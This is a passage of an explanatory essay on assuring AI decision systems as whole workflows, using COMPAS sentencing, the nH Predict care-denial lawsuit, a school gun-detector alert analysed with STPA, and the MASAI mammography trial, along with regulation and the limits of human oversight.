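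- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions for judges, including that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. The justices called a risk score "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because a sentence also serves to punish and deter.

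The maker of COMPAS announced the ruling under the heading *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*, which is accurate but leaves out how narrow the approval is.

The limits are hard to apply, however. A judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community but not to determine whether the offender goes to prison, and for many offenders those are the same decision. It is also hard to check whether a judge has kept to the limits. Horne named the risk assessment among his reasons at sentencing. He later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". Babler, who had seen the same kind of score, later said that his sentence would probably have been different without it. Written cautions may help, but police have treated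 face matches as proof despite "investigative lead only" warnings.

### nH Predict and the length of care

The third case concerns care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which built a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. In November 2023, the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

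The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

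A target of keeping each stay within 1% of its predicted length would turn the forecast into a limit. Suppose that the tool predicts 20 days for each of 300 patients, of whom 100 need 14 days, 100 need 20 and 100 need 26. The forecast is exactly right on average, but the target allows a difference of only about five hours. If staff hold every stay to the target, the 100 patients who need 26 days lose about six days of care. A target for the average of all stays would be much less harmful, because staff could balance long stays against short ones.

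The target would also make the tool look more accurate. If staff end nearly every stay on the predicted day, the recorded stays will match the predictions almost perfectly. The insurer could then report excellent accuracy, but the figure would measure how closely staff followed the target.

According to Potter, the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients did so. Among 100,000 patients with a denial, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the overall share of wrong denials could be well below 90%.

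The reversals are also weak evidence about the algorithm in particular. In 2023, patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures suggest that insurers wrongly deny a great deal of care and that most patients never challenge the denials.

| Statement | Basis in late 2026 |
|---|---|
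| Staff had a target of 1% around the predicted stay | Internal documents, as Potter describes them |
| UnitedHealth used a flawed tool to deny care | Allegation |
| About 90% of appealed denials were reversed | Allegation |
| UnitedHealth must hand over documents about nH Predict | Court order |

A federal judge made that order in March 2026, according to Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. By late September the suit had also survived a major challenge, Potter reports. Neither step decides whether the allegations are true. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth's services, faces a similar suit. The prior evidence for nH Predict can be labeled "vendor's claim only" at best, since the size of its database, six million patients, doesn't show how accurate its forecasts are.

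### Wrong target or wrong use

Whether we call these cases model failures or misuse determines who should have checked the score. If the model predicted the wrong thing, the developer should have compared its target with the product's purpose. If people applied a sound prediction to the wrong decision, whoever introduced the score there should have checked that it suited that decision.

The care-management score failed mainly because of the model itself. Its stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, but its developer trained it to predict costs. The developer had the data to find the problem, as it showed when it repeated the analysis on its own patients. Hospitals could also have found it by comparing scores with their own medical records, but a hospital that buys a score for health needs can reasonably expect it to measure them.

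Using COMPAS in sentencing is closer to misuse. The tool predicted what Northpointe had said it would predict, and the corrections department's own report warned against using it to set sentences. The state had the main duty to check the scores because it had put them in front of judges. Yet by July 2016, four years after Wisconsin adopted COMPAS, nobody had completed a study of its accuracy for the state's own population. Northpointe also bears some responsibility, because a company that publicises a court's approval of a new use should be able to show that its score suits that use.

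The distinction matters less for nH Predict, because UnitedHealth both owns the developer and decides coverage. If the allegations are right, the forecasts could be reasonable for planning how many beds a nursing home will need, and the fault would lie in the target for staff. The insurer could find out how much harm the target did without examining the algorithm, by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

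## Testing and assuring the whole system

System-level assurance is a safety argument that covers a model together with its users, workflow and organisation, whereas model-centric assurance relies only on properties of the model, such as its calibration or AUC. For example, if independent doctors reviewed a random sample of an insurer's denials, they would test the forecast, the staff target and the appeals process together.

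### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers have traditionally estimated a machine's safety by working out how often each part fails and combining the results. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that this works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone, they don't form feedback loops, and engineers can examine their interactions two parts at a time. Software and people often break these conditions.

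The handbook's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the engines when sensitive sensors on its legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

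In another case, rental cars had an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When people took the cars on ferries in Washington state, the ferries' motion set off the devices, and the cars blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived.

The lander's requirements were arguably wrong, which would itself be a failure, but the software would have passed a test against them. Similarly, a gun detector can pass a test of its error rate when nobody has tested how a cancellation reaches the principal.

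Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property*, but for a different reason. They argue that a model often lacks the context it needs to act safely. A model that writes an email about an urgent deadline has no information about whether the link in it leads to a project page or a fraudulent site. To rule out helping with such fraud, it would have to refuse to write emails.

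Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also set aside people's reliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. But the point about missing context still applies to a gun detector, because the video it receives doesn't show whether a principal has read a text message.

### The case for testing the model

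Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also see some use in work on models.

A developer can test a model on thousands of stored cases without recruiting users, and other buyers can use the result. Some properties can also be proved. The theorem behind a certified radius doesn't depend on where an image comes from, so a certificate for a given image is equally valid in any hospital.

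Measured properties carry over less well to new settings. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI systems that read mammograms without a radiologist have an average AUC of about 0.89, but the 95% prediction interval for a new setting runs from 0.73 to 0.96. A screening programme would therefore have to test such a system on its own images.

The best argument for testing the model is that good procedures cannot make up for a bad model. Suppose a school's detector sends alerts to a reviewer, and police respond only to alerts the reviewer confirms.

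| Guns the detector catches | Correct alerts the reviewer confirms | Guns that get a response, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 57 |
| 60% | 100% | 60 |
| 95% | 60% | 57 |
| 95% | 95% | 90 |

If a detector catches 60% of guns, the whole system can't catch more than 60%, even with a perfect reviewer, because nobody reviews a gun that triggers no alert. If the detector catches 95% but the reviewer wrongly cancels 40% of the correct alerts, the system catches only 57%. The school therefore needs evidence about both the detector and the reviewer.

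### An alert, a reviewer and a responder

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause harm even if nothing in it breaks. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines keep the system within safe limits by giving instructions and receiving information about the results. A simplified version of the Kenwood High School alert can illustrate the method's four steps. A detector sends an image to a reviewer and an alert to a responder at the school. The reviewer can send the responder a message cancelling the alert, and the responder can call the police.

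The analysis starts with the losses to prevent, here death or injury and the wrongful detention of a student. The analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances:

- H1: Armed police confront an unarmed person because of an alert.
- H2: Somebody has a gun in the school and the police don't know.

A hazard should not blame a particular part, as in "the detector makes a mistake", because that would narrow the search for causes too early. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that police must not confront an unarmed person because of an alert. Another constraint should cover what happens when prevention fails. If police are on their way to a false alert, somebody must find out that it is false and stop them in time.

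The second step is to map who controls what, and what information each controller has.

| Controller | Actions | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Cancels the alert or lets it stand | The image |
| Responder | Calls the police or doesn't | The alert and any cancellation |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing this map can be enough to expose a flaw. In this case, the reviewer cannot tell whether the responder has seen the cancellation.

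In the third step, the analysts ask how each action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: somebody fails to take the action when it is needed, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late.

| | Reviewer's cancellation | Responder's call to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The image shows no gun, but the reviewer doesn't cancel (H1) | Somebody has a gun, but the responder doesn't call (H2) |
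| Given | The reviewer cancels although somebody has a gun (H2) | The responder calls after a cancellation (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | The reviewer cancels after the responder has called the police (H1) | The responder waits too long to report a real gun (H2) |

The fourth possibility doesn't apply to a message or a call, because neither has a meaningful duration. It would apply to a lockdown, because staff could end it while somebody with a gun was still in the building.

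The last step is to ask why each unsafe action might happen and why a safe action might have no effect. The table shows a design requirement derived from each possible cause of one unsafe action, calling the police about an alert that the reviewer cancels.

| Possible cause | Design requirement |
|---|---|
| The cancellation never arrives | The responder must acknowledge it, and the reviewer must telephone if no acknowledgement comes within 30 seconds |
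| The responder overlooks the cancellation among other messages | The cancellation must replace the alert on every screen that showed it |
| The responder doesn't know that anyone is checking the image | The alert must show that a review is under way and when it will end |
| School rules tell the responder to report every alert | The rules must make an exception for cancelled alerts |
| The responder calls before the reviewer cancels | The cancellation must also go to the police dispatcher |

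At Kenwood, 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, so a reviewer waiting for an acknowledgement would have had plenty of time to phone.

None of these five requirements concerns the detector's accuracy. Accuracy matters elsewhere in the analysis, because a missed gun can lead directly to H2 and many false alerts leave the reviewer less time for each image.

Reducing one of the two hazards can also increase the other. If the responder always waits for the reviewer, fewer false alerts reach the police, but the response to a real gun starts later. STPA exposes this conflict but doesn't resolve it, because it considers the worst case and doesn't estimate how likely each event is. The school still has to decide how long the responder should wait.

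Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. They promote the method, though, and finding more possible causes does not necessarily prevent more accidents. Still, most of the requirements in the table would be cheap to meet, and a school could write them down before it bought a detector.

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to advanced AI systems, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that timing errors may be especially hard to overcome in these systems, because an AI system can act much faster than the person meant to control it.

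### Where calibration fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Burton (2022) shows in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* how statistical evidence fits into one. The developer writes down assumptions A about the setting and guarantees G about the model's output. Ideally, for every input i,

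if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds,

where M(i) is the output. Nobody can check every input of a realistic system, so the developer instead shows that

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability.

G can require calibration, such as that about 80% of the objects detected with a confidence of 0.8 are really there, or robustness, such as that a little sensor noise doesn't change the output. G can also limit how errors cluster, because a car may still be safe if it misses a pedestrian in one video frame but not if it misses them in ten frames in a row, even if its average error rate is low.

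Burton says the safety case also needs arguments that the assumptions stay true in service and that the requirements are the right ones, but he leaves both outside his framework. Many of the failures in hospitals, police departments and schools arose from assumptions that did not hold in service or from the wrong requirements. The hospital cost score, for instance, met a requirement to predict spending when the requirement should have been about illness.

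A safety case for the school alert might contain these claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector catches nearly all visible guns in this school's light | Sensitivity on local video, robustness tests |
| Reviewers have time for every alert | Expected number of alerts at the chosen threshold |
| Reviewers judge images correctly and quickly | Drills with real and false alerts |
| A cancellation reaches everybody who got the alert | Message logs, drills with a phone switched off |
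| Nobody calls the police about a cancelled alert | Drills, records of calls |
| All of this remains true | Checks after changes in staff, software or rules |

Statistical evidence about the detector supports the first two claims. The argument fails without it, but even a perfect detector score would give the school no evidence for the other four.

### Testing people and AI together

Joint activity testing, which researchers at Ohio State University began developing in 2020, is a more formal counterpart to these drills. Testers give people a range of realistic cases, including ones where the AI does well, is mediocre or is badly wrong, and report how people perform in each group. The Ohio State experiment with nursing students used this method. Most of the team's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants.

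The results need separate reporting because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose that people alone make the right decision in 80% of cases. With an AI's help they are right in 85% of the cases where the AI is right and in 20% of those where it is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, average accuracy is

0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 20% = 81.75%.

Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 20% in the cases where the AI is wrong, even though the average has gone up slightly. If those cases include most of the emergencies, the hospital may be worse off, but a buyer who looked only at the average might conclude that the AI helps.

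In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the developers of the method add that fixing each fault a test reveals is not enough, because no test finds them all and a fix can introduce new ones. They want tests to show whether people can recognise and recover from mistakes nobody foresaw. They also say that every AI tool they tested had looked impressive on its own, but each joint test revealed significant weaknesses.

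How people work with a model can affect the whole system's results. Singh (2025) compared several ways of combining human and AI judgements about improvised explosive devices. The results changed significantly when only the human's part in the process changed and the AI's technical performance stayed constant.

Joint activity tests measure decisions in a simulation. Only a trial of the whole workflow in real use can show whether patients live longer or fewer students are wrongly detained.

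### The MASAI mammography trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is one of the largest of this kind. In Sweden's standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or a workflow with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

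An early safety check covered the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the new workflow wasn't missing cancers that double reading would have found.

The main question was how many interval cancers would occur, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* provides the figures for cancers found at screening.

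| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI workflow also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The researchers had planned to accept the AI workflow as no worse than double reading if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher, allowing for chance. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the workflow narrowly passed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credits the AI workflow with the 12% reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval doesn't support that, since it runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

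The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have appeared later, so those women gained from early treatment, but others might never have caused illness.

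The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a tumour that would never have caused harm can also be small and invasive. The trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die.

MASAI's advantage over a test of the software alone is that its result includes all the workflow's effects on the radiologists. If a radiologist trusted a low score and overlooked a cancer, that cancer counts against the AI group. The trial can't separate the effects of the software, the rule for double reading and the marks on the images, but a screening programme doesn't need that breakdown if it copies the whole workflow.

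The programme needs to resemble the Swedish one for the trial's results to apply. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. A clinic with inexperienced readers might get a different result, because such readers were the most likely to follow wrong advice in earlier experiments.

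### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act has separate requirements for the model and for the people who oversee it. The requirements cover high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, education and policing. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police.

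When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes a Romanian hospital whose software alerts nurses to patients who are getting worse. The hospital already treated the software as high risk and had its own procedure for using it, although the Act's duties for users did not yet apply at the time of the study.

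The developers of joint activity testing criticise Article 14 for requiring human oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. This is a little harsh, since the article mentions automation bias. But awareness of this bias doesn't prevent it, and the article does not expressly require an experiment showing that overseers catch the system's mistakes.

The US FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors comes closer to requiring such an experiment. When a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm, the agency expects the manufacturer to watch representative users perform the critical tasks, with at least 15 people from each group of users. If 10% of users would make a certain mistake, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it. If 2% would make it, the chance is only 26%, so a product used by thousands of nurses could pass the test and still cause regular mistakes.

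Once a device is on sale, manufacturers normally have 30 days to file the reports that go into the FDA's MAUDE database, or 5 days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Babic and colleagues argue that the categories in these reports suit broken hardware better than AI, since a gradual loss of accuracy may involve no single malfunction. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 suggests that manufacturers of AI devices also plan how to monitor performance after sale.

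The international standard ISO 21448 covers vehicle hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Burton explains that these can come from limits in what the system can do and from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road. The standard requires numerical criteria for acceptable risk and targets for testing them.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case that covers the product's whole life, including maintenance, and the people who interact with it. It doesn't set a pass mark, such as a number of miles without a crash. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding, so a company can choose to follow only part of it.

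### Cost

Testing a whole system is slow and expensive. The MASAI trial's final results appeared almost five years after the first women joined. Joint activity testing, its developers acknowledge, costs more and takes longer than an automated test of an algorithm. A small hospital could reasonably ask whether it must run a trial for every alert it installs.

Testing the whole system need not take too much work, because the amount of testing can depend on how much harm a failure would do. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI that advises clinicians, acknowledges the concern that a full evaluation is too much work. It asks evaluators to decide which parts of the system to measure and to write down what they assume about the rest. An afternoon of drills would be enough to find out whether a cancelled alert reaches a school principal, while a national screening programme warrants a trial.

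### Tests that go out of date

A trial result applies to the workflow tested, and workflows change. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, exams scoring below 10 go to a single reader, so about half as many of these cancers would get a single reading with the newer version.

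That looks like an improvement, but the trial did not test it. Radiologists might, for example, become less careful with low scores once they learn how rarely women with those scores have cancer.

Such updates are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received a new software version. They propose repeating the relevant checks after any important change in the model, data or workflow, and deciding in advance which results would lead the hospital to restrict or withdraw the system.

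A safety case makes this more manageable. If the school replaces its detector, it needs new evidence about sensitivity and the number of alerts, but the drills with the cancellation message may still be valid. If it hires a new principal, it has to repeat the drills, but the evidence about the detector may still be valid. Tests of the model alone also go out of date, so the objection is not a reason to prefer them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin concede that there is little evidence so far that such governance reduces harm to patients.

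### Overseers who cannot oversee

A more fundamental objection is that the human part of the system may not work. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies can also make matters worse, because an agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

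Experiments support the first part of this argument. In one that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, 457 clinicians worked with a deliberately biased AI, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Images that explained the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce this drop.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an organisation can keep a nominal reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to disagree. A safety case that assumes such a reviewer will catch the model's errors is no better than one that ignores people.

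But this is an objection to assuming that oversight works, and tests of the whole system check whether it does. Human review can also succeed, as it did when security staff cancelled the false alert at Kenwood. They had a clear image, a simple question to answer and the authority to cancel, whereas a judge who sees a risk score cannot quickly check whether it is right.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review both. If officials in tests approve wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, the agency would have to redesign the process or do without the algorithm.
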